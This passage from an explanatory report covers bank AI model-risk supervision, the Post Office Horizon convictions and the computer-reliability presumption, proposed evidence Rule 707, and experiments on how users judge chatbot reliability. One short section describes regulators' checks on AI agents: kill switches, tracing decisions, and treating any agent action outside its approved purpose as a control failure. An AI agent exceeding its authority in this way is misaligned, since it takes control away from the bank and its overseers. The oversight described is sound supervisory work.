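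A bank still has to manage the risks of a tool that guidance excludes. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) makes this point and reports that regulators think the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance. Detailed instructions about a particular generation of chatbots might well be out of date within a year, but the principles last longer. A bank could draw 250 of its chatbot's answers about fees, compare them with the price list and count the errors, much as supervisors count exceedances. It would have to ask some questions several times, because the answers can vary, and repeat the test when the supplier changed the model. This is more work than testing a fixed formula, but it is the same kind of work.

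The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the agencies' own principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to a model's materiality. The guidance covers even a minor statistical model but excludes a language model that helps to decide on mortgages, because of how the language model works.

India's central bank, by contrast, included generative and agentic systems in the final guidance on model risk it issued in December 2026, according to Business Standard's *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*. Banks must arrange human oversight, verify outputs, and deal with variable outputs and limited explainability. If a supplier won't reveal how its model works, banks may instead test how stable and robust its outputs are. It is too early to know whether these broad requirements prevent any errors, but they show that a supervisor can write general rules for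 these systems while the systems are still changing.

### What examiners ask in the meantime

American examiners were soon asking about generative and agentic AI anyway. In June 2026 CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and to say whether they had "kill switches". Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October the questions had turned to AI agents. Regulators wanted to know what limits banks placed on agents, whether staff could trace an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down. Most of the reported questions concern safeguards around the system rather than how often it is wrong.

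On 4 November the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. The OCC (2026) advises them to classify each use by its possible consequences, the power given to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework restores the principle of proportionate scrutiny, which the April exclusion had set aside for these systems.

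Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the reversibility of a decision among the factors that examiners may consider. The framework has four illustrative risk tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions are in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting is in the second.

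According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also recognises that testing a system once before launch may be insufficient when outputs vary from run to run, or when a new prompt or a supplier's update changes the system's behaviour. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) highlights the framework's suggestion that a bank may treat any action outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. This would catch an agent that exceeded its authority without doing harm, which a count of bad outcomes would miss.

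But the document is written for examiners and creates no new expectations. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, and Mayer Brown describes its language as largely permissive, covering what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. A bank can use it to anticipate what an examiner might ask, but can't tell from it which answers would be adequate.

The agencies had promised in April to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. It was still only a plan in June, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by the start of December 2026, so its questions are unknown. In an earlier request in 2021, the same three agencies and two others asked banks and consumer groups how firms were using AI, how they controlled it, and whether the rules needed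 clarifying, according to the CFPB's *Agencies seek wide range of views*. The FDIC has since published a separate request that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes its subject as examinations of banks' information technology. One of the FDIC's questions is how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of a new tool from a properly controlled experiment.

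## The Post Office Horizon accounts: a legal presumption that the computer was right

The American guidance on bank models does not cover ordinary accounting software. Britain's Post Office has used such software, called Horizon, for its branch accounts since 1999. English courts convicted hundreds of people based on Horizon's figures without requiring the Post Office to establish how often or in what circumstances those figures were wrong.

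### How a shortfall became a crime

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run post office branches. They entered each sale, payment and cash delivery in Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied and maintained. Horizon then calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmasters counted the cash and stock. If they counted less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

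A shortfall can appear when no money is missing. In 2015 a worker at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded £8,000 in cash, and the screen failed to clear. She pressed the key several more times, and Horizon recorded the same £8,000 four times. Its accounts then showed £24,000 more than the branch had received.

The Post Office generally treated shortfalls as the sub-postmaster's debt, and many sub-postmasters paid from their savings. Horizon would not move on to the next accounting period until the user had settled the balance or agreed to settle it. To keep their branches open, some recorded cash they did not have. That exposed them to a charge of false accounting, even if the original shortfall was an error. The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, and it used the shortfall as evidence that money was missing and that the person in charge of the branch had taken it.

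Published totals of the people affected differ. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports over 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Flinders's *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* reports that Parliament legislated in 2024 to overturn about 900 convictions, after more than 100 appeals had succeeded. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. The totals may differ partly because the sources include different prosecutors' cases. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that a government department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support.

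### From proof to presumption

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made prosecutors show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. They also had to show there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that misuse of the computer had made the records inaccurate.

This test was often easy to pass. In R v Shephard, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, although she was not a computer expert. At other times section 69 caused needless trouble. Drivers accused of drink-driving challenged a breath-testing machine because its clock was wrong, although this did not affect the alcohol reading, and the case went to the House of Lords.

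The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that section 69 "serves no useful purpose," the Law Gazette reports. Parliament repealed it in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000, the year prosecutions based on Horizon began. Courts then fell back on an older common law presumption about mechanical instruments. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes its current form as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had argued for the change in the Law Commission's consultation.

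Solicitors Journal cites the barrister Paul Marshall, who calls the repeal a "colossal" error. He says it rested on the false beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and that they cause most of them. The presumption makes more sense for a watch, because anyone can check a watch against another one. If Horizon's code was wrong, the system could run exactly as instructed and still produce a false balance. A sub-postmaster had no second Horizon system to compare it with.

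It is uncertain how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known civil or criminal case in which anyone quoted the presumption against a sub-postmaster. But a presumption can affect a trial without being mentioned, because it spares the prosecution from having to call evidence that the computer was reliable. Many defendants also pleaded guilty, so no court examined the figures in their cases.

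### What one branch could see

In principle, a defendant only had to produce some evidence that Horizon might have been wrong, and the prosecution would then have to show that it was working. But a sub-postmaster saw only her own branch's figures, and an intermittent software fault, a miscounted drawer or a dishonest assistant could each leave her with the same unexplained shortfall.

Fujitsu's support staff could compare branches using their incident records and a Known Error Log, which described faults and their symptoms so that engineers could recognise them. One fault, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could stop a counter from exchanging data with others in the same branch, which could lead staff to enter a transfer twice. A Fujitsu engineer wrote in 2006 that the fault had been around for years and affected a number of branches most weeks.

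Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, tried harder than most to challenge Horizon. Her defence hired an expert and asked for records of the system's faults, but did not get all it asked for. At her trial in 2010, the prosecution told the jury that Horizon was robust and that she would have been aware of any real problem, and she went to prison. Around the time of the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff were discussing a bug that had affected about 60 branches. It could make a branch's accounts appear to balance on its screen while the central records showed a discrepancy. Notes of the discussion listed a possible effect on legal cases among the risks of letting the bug become widely known.

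In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra and 38 others, finding that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made their trials unfair.

### The 2019 judgment

A court first examined Horizon thoroughly in a civil case that 555 sub-postmasters brought against the Post Office. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing the Known Error Log. Once the claimants' expert had access to the log and the incident records, he could trace the same faults across branches.

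Experts for both sides agreed they had seen strong evidence of between 12 and 29 distinct bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. In its "Horizon Issues" judgment, the High Court (2019) found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times, in both the original system and the online version that replaced it in 2010. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to the judgment, lists the years in which each bug occurred.

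The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch data remotely, without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. Its denial mattered because, if nobody else could alter a branch's accounts, suspicion fell on the people who worked there.

Fraser found that the original Horizon was not remotely robust, that the first online version was better but still questionable, and that the version in use since 2017 was much better. Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), written for the Post Office while the judgment was in draft, said the Post Office had lost "on virtually every point" and that the one positive result was the finding that the current system was "relatively robust."

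The trial concerned the system in general, so the judgment did not decide which claimants' shortfalls came from bugs. But in a criminal court, a real possibility that a bug caused a shortfall is a reason to doubt that the defendant stole anything.

### Why a rare fault can still explain half the shortfalls

A court trying someone over a shortfall reported by Horizon needs to know what proportion of such shortfalls are false. The error rate across all accounts does not measure this, because most of the millions of accounts Horizon processed balanced and never led to an accusation. Horizon could seldom be wrong overall and still be wrong about a large share of the shortfalls it reported.

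Suppose that 10,000 branches each produce one account a month, or 120,000 a year in total. Suppose also that a bug creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000, that theft creates a real one equally often, and that shortfalls have no other cause. Each year, 12 shortfalls will be false and 12 will be real. Although 99.99% of accounts have no false shortfall, half of the people whose accounts show a shortfall are innocent.

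If b is the rate of false shortfalls and t is the rate of shortfalls due to theft, and the two rarely coincide, the share of shortfalls that are false is

b / (b + t)

This share depends on how the two rates compare, so a very low b is no comfort if t is also very low.

| Shortfalls due to theft | Share that are false if bugs affect 1 account in 10,000 | Share that are false if bugs affect 1 in 100,000 |
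|---|---|---|
| 1 account in 1,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 50% |

Honest mistakes, such as miscounts and typing errors, weaken the evidence further. If they cause another eight shortfalls in every 10,000 accounts, only one shortfall in ten is due to theft. Even if the computer never erred, a court could not use its records to identify which shortfalls were thefts.

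Several shortfalls at the same branch can be weaker evidence of guilt than they appear, because one fault may cause them all. If false shortfalls occur independently in one in 10,000 monthly accounts, the chance of one in each of two given months is one in 100 million. But if the bug occurs only at the 1% of branches with a certain equipment fault, and affects 1% of their accounts, the overall rate is still one in 10,000, while the chance of two in a row at a randomly chosen branch is one in a million, a hundred times higher. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, assuming independence gives far too low a figure. The Callendar Square fault did recur at the same branch.

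An investigator can better judge whether someone stole money by looking for it. Suppose a search of bank records would find unexplained cash for half of all thieves but only 5% of innocent people. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the search, finding such cash would raise the probability of theft to 91%, and finding none would lower it to 34%. The Post Office often prosecuted without tracing the money.

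### What could replace the presumption

The best argument for the presumption is that nearly every trial now involves computer records, such as phone logs, card payments and security footage timestamps. If the prosecution had to call an engineer to vouch for every device, trials would stall, and guilty defendants could demand proof just to cause delay. According to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025), the Ministry of Justice noted that changing the rule could affect the speed of prosecutions, particularly those with a lot of digital evidence.

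This is a good reason not to demand full proof for every record, but it does not justify requiring no evidence when a whole case rests on one disputed system. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Marshall and Bev Littlewood, whose work on flight software appears above, proposed a two-stage requirement. An organisation relying on its computer records would first disclose any audits of the system, its known faults, and how they were recorded and fixed. It would have to prove the system reliable only if those documents gave grounds for doubt. The first stage should take a well-run organisation little work, because it will already have the documents.

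Disclosure has weaknesses too. A defendant needs an expert to interpret a long fault log, and probably public money to pay the expert. Suppliers who expect to disclose their logs may record less in them, and a reader may not be able to tell that a log is incomplete. The Post Office already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence. According to Legal Cheek, the ministry cautions that new rules of evidence would not deal with deliberate failures to disclose. A sub-postmaster who had never heard of the log could not ask for it, but a standard request would at least make a refusal visible.

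*PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tiers of scrutiny, with the burden on the prosecution. Stricter rules appear workable, judging by a minister's letter that Lord Arbuthnot described to the House of Lords in March 2026. In France, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, while German systems must pass formal tests before anyone can rely on their output. Arbuthnot remarked that criminal justice in such countries had not ground to a halt.

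### What the UK government has done

The Ministry of Justice opened its call for evidence on 21 January 2025 and closed it that April. It does not appear to have published a response. In March 2026 Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, complained in the Lords that the government had put the subject in the "too hard to deal with" category.

Peers tried to use the Victims and Courts Bill to abolish the presumption. Under their Amendment 21, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would have answered the objection about stalled trials, since most records would have gone unchallenged. But Baroness Kidron asked how people accused because of a glitch could make their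 case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March after talks with the minister. Arbuthnot left those talks with the impression that the minister would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. He noted that this would leave the presumption in place. In June 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026), discussing expert witnesses, agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, which remains a matter of common law. If the same holds for computer evidence, the rules could require prosecutors to disclose fault logs but could not abolish the presumption.

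The government has moved faster on compensation. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that the government had paid over £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 people by the end of September 2026. Most of them were never prosecuted. In October the government announced an independent investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon.

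One of those earlier programs, Capture, was used in some branches between 1992 and 2000. Forensic investigators concluded in 2024 that there was a "reasonable likelihood" that it had caused shortfalls for which the Post Office blamed users. Patricia Owen, a Capture user, received a suspended sentence for theft in 1998, while section 69 was still in force. Her case went to the Court of Appeal after her death, and by March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the appeal. If the court finds her conviction unsafe, her case will be a reason not to simply restore the old rule, because someone who knows nothing about a computer's bugs may still give a general assurance that it was working properly.

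### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling an expert witness to show that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. An expert who relies on an AI tool has to meet this test, but someone who merely operates the tool and reports its answer may not have to. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the culprit. No rule squarely prevents this, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

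The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the draft, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standards if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, critics warned that the rule might catch routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and that the cost of experts would favour richer litigants. Civil liberties lawyers replied that courts were already receiving AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

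The committee decided in May 2026 not to move the rule forward for now. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised draft that covers only artificial intelligence and requires the party offering the evidence to give its opponent reasonable notice. That party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, and some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests. The draft thus ordinarily requires an explanation rather than a measurement, though a validation test would show more directly how often a system is wrong.

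The committee heard from expert panels on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software." In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that any version of the proposed rule was more than three years from taking effect. The rule would apply to evidence parties offer at trial, not to a judge who privately asks a chatbot what a word means.

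Even if the revised rule were in force, it would probably not apply to a system like Horizon, because the rule defines artificial intelligence as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and Horizon added up transactions.

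## Readers shown one chatbot answer or several: experiments on how users judge reliability

Someone using a chatbot can get a second answer by asking again, which a sub-postmaster faced with Horizon's figures could not do. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. But a chat window normally shows one answer at a time, and most users have no particular reason to ask twice. Researchers have run experiments on how people judge a chatbot's reliability from a single answer, and whether they judge it more accurately when they can see its answers vary.

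### What a chat window leaves out

A language model produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the program usually picks one partly at random. For example, a model asked which country has the highest life expectancy might give Japan a probability of 60% and Hong Kong 40% (these percentages are invented). If the program picks Japan, the text that follows builds on that choice, so the supporting details usually fit. The reader sees a fluent paragraph about Japan and no sign of Hong Kong. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT gave both answers to this question. The correct answer for 2023 was Hong Kong.

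Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, argue that chatbots make this worse by imitating conversation, which leads people to see the program as an expert with one definite answer to each question.

How much a second, matching answer should raise a user's confidence depends on how the chatbot fails. Systems A and B in the first section were both right 90% of the time. A user might ask each of them the same yes-or-no question twice and get the same answer both times. The chance that A is right is still 90%, because A always repeats its first answer. For B, whose runs succeed or fail independently, the chance rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 99%. A user who doesn't know which kind of system she has can't tell how much more to trust a repeated answer.

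Taking the majority answer from several runs can make a chatbot less accurate. If it answers a question correctly only 40% of the time, the majority of three runs is right 35% of the time, and the majority of eleven only 25%. Swoopes and colleagues worry that a model may give the wrong answer more often than the right one, and this appears to happen with one of their own test questions. In that question, Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Who has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but in one set of ten GPT-4 replies printed in the paper, eight begin by naming Keira. Two of those eight later switch to Clarissa, and another concludes that nobody has an elder brother.

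### Judging from a single answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people each use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to answer three questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of the 48 attempts, and in nine of those the participant ended up with the same wrong answer. Participants' average confidence in these nine answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than in the correct answers they took from ChatGPT.

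The participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts that challenged ChatGPT or asked it for more detail. They changed their answers in only three of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

Sixteen people are too few for reliable percentages, so Kim and colleagues followed up with a controlled experiment on 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's replies using ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. Theta was wrong half the time, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Some replies gave only an answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources, or both.

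| What Theta's reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | +5 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | +3 |

If readers could tell good answers from bad, the last column would show a large positive number. For participants who saw only an answer, the number was negative, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding an explanation made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources instead of an explanation made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

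Sources had this effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants avoided Theta's wrong answer 37% of the time when they opened a source, compared with 24% when they did not. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. These sources were also real and relevant, unlike some that chatbots cite.

The best format depends on how often the chatbot is right. When Theta was right half the time, readers answered 52.6% of questions correctly if they saw sources alone and 51.5% if they saw both sources and an explanation. If readers behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the figures would be 69.2% and 74.2%. Kim and colleagues make the same point without doing this calculation. A company that wants to choose the safer format therefore has to measure its chatbot's accuracy first.

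### When readers can see a contradiction

Lee and colleagues gave 252 people in Britain and the United States one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They had generated the passages with ChatGPT 3.5 in September 2023, then edited them to match closely except for the country. The correct passages named the United Kingdom, and the wrong ones named Germany. Participants first gave their own answer, then read the passages, answered three comprehension questions, and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale.

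Contradictions between passages lowered the ratings by about 0.16 standard deviations. They also raised comprehension by about 0.13, although this appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct. The gain was clear for people who read two passages but not significant for those who read three. Lee and colleagues suspect that three passages took too much effort to compare and that many readers went with the majority.

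The comprehension score partly reflects whether people settled on the right country, because one of the three questions was about that. But contradictions also improved scores on a detail whose wording differed between passages, which suggests that some people were reading more closely. One participant said the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

The paper also counts how many people switched from their first answer to the one in the passages. Adding its groups together gives these totals.

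| Passages | Began with the wrong answer, passages mostly or all right | Began with the right answer, passages mostly or all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 switched (95%) | 18 of 19 switched (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 switched (71%) | 11 of 16 switched (69%) |

A dissenting passage made people less willing to follow the majority, by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. The groups of 16 and 19 people were too small for exact percentages to be reliable, and everyone answered the same question, so the pattern might differ on other subjects. However, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which a second opinion that disagreed with an AI system made people rely on the system less, whether or not it was correct.

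A contradiction within one reply may be more useful, because the reader can sometimes see which part is wrong. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

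This comparison is also weaker than the rest of the experiment. The researchers did not insert the contradictions themselves, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways that made people doubtful. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the experiment did not test whether contradictions would make readers doubt right answers too.

Swoopes and colleagues showed many more answers to nineteen people at a university, most of them graduate students. Each person saw one reply from GPT-4 to a question, ten replies, and another ten with similar sentences highlighted in matching colours. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the program chooses words, to 1 so that the replies would differ noticeably. The number of replies had no statistically significant effect on participants' questionnaire answers about trust, workload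 or how human the system seemed.

That result leaves open whether seeing ten answers makes a difference. A study in which 19 people each try every version has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of two-thirds of a standard deviation, but would usually miss one as small as those Lee and colleagues found. Ten replies may also have been too many to read in the four minutes participants had.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with more capable models, which probably make fewer obvious mistakes on questions like these. The findings about readers are likely to remain accurate for longer than the error rates. If newer models contradict themselves less often but still make some errors, users will get fewer of the warnings that helped some of Theta's readers.

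### When the answers agree

Several of the people Swoopes and colleagues interviewed treated agreement between answers as a sign of accuracy. One said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Another inferred from ten matching replies that the model was probably drawing on a reliable source. This inference is reasonable with a chatbot like system B but not with one like system A.

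Some participants saw variation as a good sign. One thought differing replies showed how much the system knew, and some of those who had asked for advice on work-life balance were glad to have a range of suggestions. But another participant, who saw the replies to the puzzle about Keira, concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about."

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured how agreement among AI advisers affects people's decisions. In their first study, 260 people each made 50 predictions with help from one, three or five advisers. Depending on their group, they predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They made an initial prediction, read the advice, then made a final one. The advisers were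 decision trees, a type of small statistical model, and each was right in 70% of cases. GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

People did better with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks. In the income task, for instance, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers gave no further benefit. The table shows how people with three advisers responded when they initially disagreed with the majority.

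| Task | Accepted correct advice: panel unanimous | Accepted correct advice: panel split | Kept own correct answer: panel unanimous | Kept own correct answer: panel split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A unanimous panel made people much more likely to accept correct advice and much less likely to keep a correct answer of their own. Following a unanimous panel can still be reasonable, because the five advisers were usually right when they all agreed, and someone who always followed them would do well on average. But that person would be wrong whenever all the advisers made the same mistake, and nothing on the screen would warn them.

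Participants' final predictions were more accurate than their first ones when the five advisers split four to one, but not when the advisers split three to two. Some participants said disagreement confused them.

These advisers were different tree models trained on the same data, whereas repeated runs of a chatbot come from a single model. Knight and Leveson found that even separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. Repeated runs have far more in common, so their agreement probably gives a user less reason to trust the answer.

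In most studies of this kind, agreement does indicate better advice, so it is hard to tell whether people respond to the information or just to the appearance of consensus. To separate the two, Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the system's separate advice from the photographs and from the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate pieces of advice agreed.

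Mishra and colleagues expected the extra detail to help most when the parts disagreed, because it would reveal a conflict that the combined advice hid. But showing people a disagreement did not change their decisions. Showing them an agreement made them follow the advice more, although agreement was no indication that the advice was correct. The participants' behaviour was understandable, because outside the experiment two sources that agree are often more reliable than two that conflict.

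In the other experiments, disagreement did make people more hesitant. The difference may come from what people were shown. Readers given two conflicting passages about Nobel laureates had to choose between them or rely on their own view. The car buyers still had a single recommendation to follow, so they could leave the conflict unresolved. A chatbot that ran a question several times and showed one combined answer above the individual answers would be more like the car experiment.

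### After people have seen a program err

Research on algorithm aversion, which Hatherley and colleagues applied to doctors, found the opposite problem. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, then asked everyone whether to tie their pay to the model's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

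These participants learned how each forecast turned out, whereas Theta's users never found out which of its answers were wrong. People may therefore rely too much on a program whose errors they can't see, then too little once they have seen a few, without learning in either case how often it fails.

A contradiction is somewhere in between, because it shows that an answer is wrong but not which one. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, and its errors are independent from one run to the next. Someone who asks every question twice will see it contradict itself on 9.5% of them, nearly double its error rate. If that puts her off, she may go back to a less accurate source. Lee and colleagues found some sign of this risk when they used their data to simulate models of different accuracy. Showing three passages lowered people's opinion of the AI at every accuracy level they tried,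 from 50% to 98%.

They recommend showing one answer when a model is more than 90% accurate and two when it is less. This limits how much users have to read, but it doesn't account for how harmful an error would be. A chatbot that gives the wrong drug dose one time in twelve would pass their threshold, and its users would never see a second answer that might have made them stop.

### Whether higher stakes make people more careful

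In the surveys on medical AI, people said understanding a system mattered more when the stakes were high. Some of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants wrote similar comments after the reoffending task, including one who "couldn't let the AI take responsibility".

People's behaviour partly fits these comments. When a single adviser disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 33% of the time in the reoffending task and 54% in the income task. But they switched less often in the dating task (43%) than in the income task, even though much less was at stake, so the subject of a task also matters. The researchers had also reminded people in the reoffending task how serious such decisions are.

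People can also be less willing to switch answers without demanding better evidence. Those in the reoffending task were harder to persuade than those in the income task, but no better at recognising when the adviser was right. They kept more of their own correct answers (73% against 49%) but accepted less of the correct advice (36% against 59%). After a disagreement, their final answer was right 49% of the time, compared with 54% in the income task.

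People may also be more careful when a researcher is watching than when they are on their own. Participants in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study opened sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT provided them, but participants in the online experiment did so in only 26%. The two studies also used different questions and a different chatbot, so being watched may explain only part of the gap.

None of these five experiments gave people the same task with different stakes, so they can't show whether stakes change behaviour. Lee and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Tsuchiya and Baba report paying participants a flat fee, with no bonus for correct answers. Participants' predictions about defendants did not affect any defendant's freedom. Lee's and Kim's teams also told participants not to search the internet for the answer, which a worried patient or careful lawyer might do.

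## Judges who ask chatbots what words mean: repeating the question as a test

American courts usually give a word in a contract or statute its "ordinary meaning", the one a typical speaker of English would give it. To find that meaning, judges consult dictionaries and their own sense of the language, and occasionally surveys or large collections of text. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, also tried chatbots and published their answers. In his first opinion on the subject, he reported each chatbot's single answer to each question. In the second, he asked the same question many times because he had noticed that the answers varied.

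### One answer per question

James Snell, a landscaper, sank a trampoline into a customer's garden, with a retaining wall around the pit and a wooden edge on top. After a child was injured on it, he wanted his insurer to cover the claim under his policy, which covered "landscaping". In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) ruled for the insurer without deciding what the word meant, because Snell had said in his application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment.

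Newsom agreed with the ruling, but he had already spent hours on the word "landscaping". The dictionaries left him unsure whether landscaping had to involve plants or be decorative. Photographs of the trampoline made him feel it was not landscaping, but he could not say why. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, and the reply included paths and fences as well as plants, and practical as well as decorative purposes. When they asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, ChatGPT answered yes. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, answered that it depended on the definition and was a matter of opinion.

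Newsom proposed that judges consider using chatbots alongside dictionaries, mainly because developers train chatbots on huge amounts of everyday writing. He thought judges should ask only what a word means in general, and decide for themselves how it applies to the facts. He also suggested trying several wordings and several models, repeating questions to see how often they got the same answer, and publishing the results. The idea is still under discussion, and Colorado Lawyer (2026) called his opinion "provocative" two years later.

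He had not yet followed most of this advice himself. His appendix contains only one answer from each chatbot to each of the two questions, four in all. As the first section showed, a single answer is weak evidence of what the next would be.

### Thirty-four answers

Judge Rosenbaum (2024) wrote the court's opinion in the second case, *United States v. Deleon*. Joseph Deleon had robbed a shop cashier at gunpoint from across the counter and left within about a minute, apparently without touching the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. The same court had previously applied that phrase to robbers who used only the threat of a gun. All three judges thought those earlier decisions were wrong, but they had to follow them.

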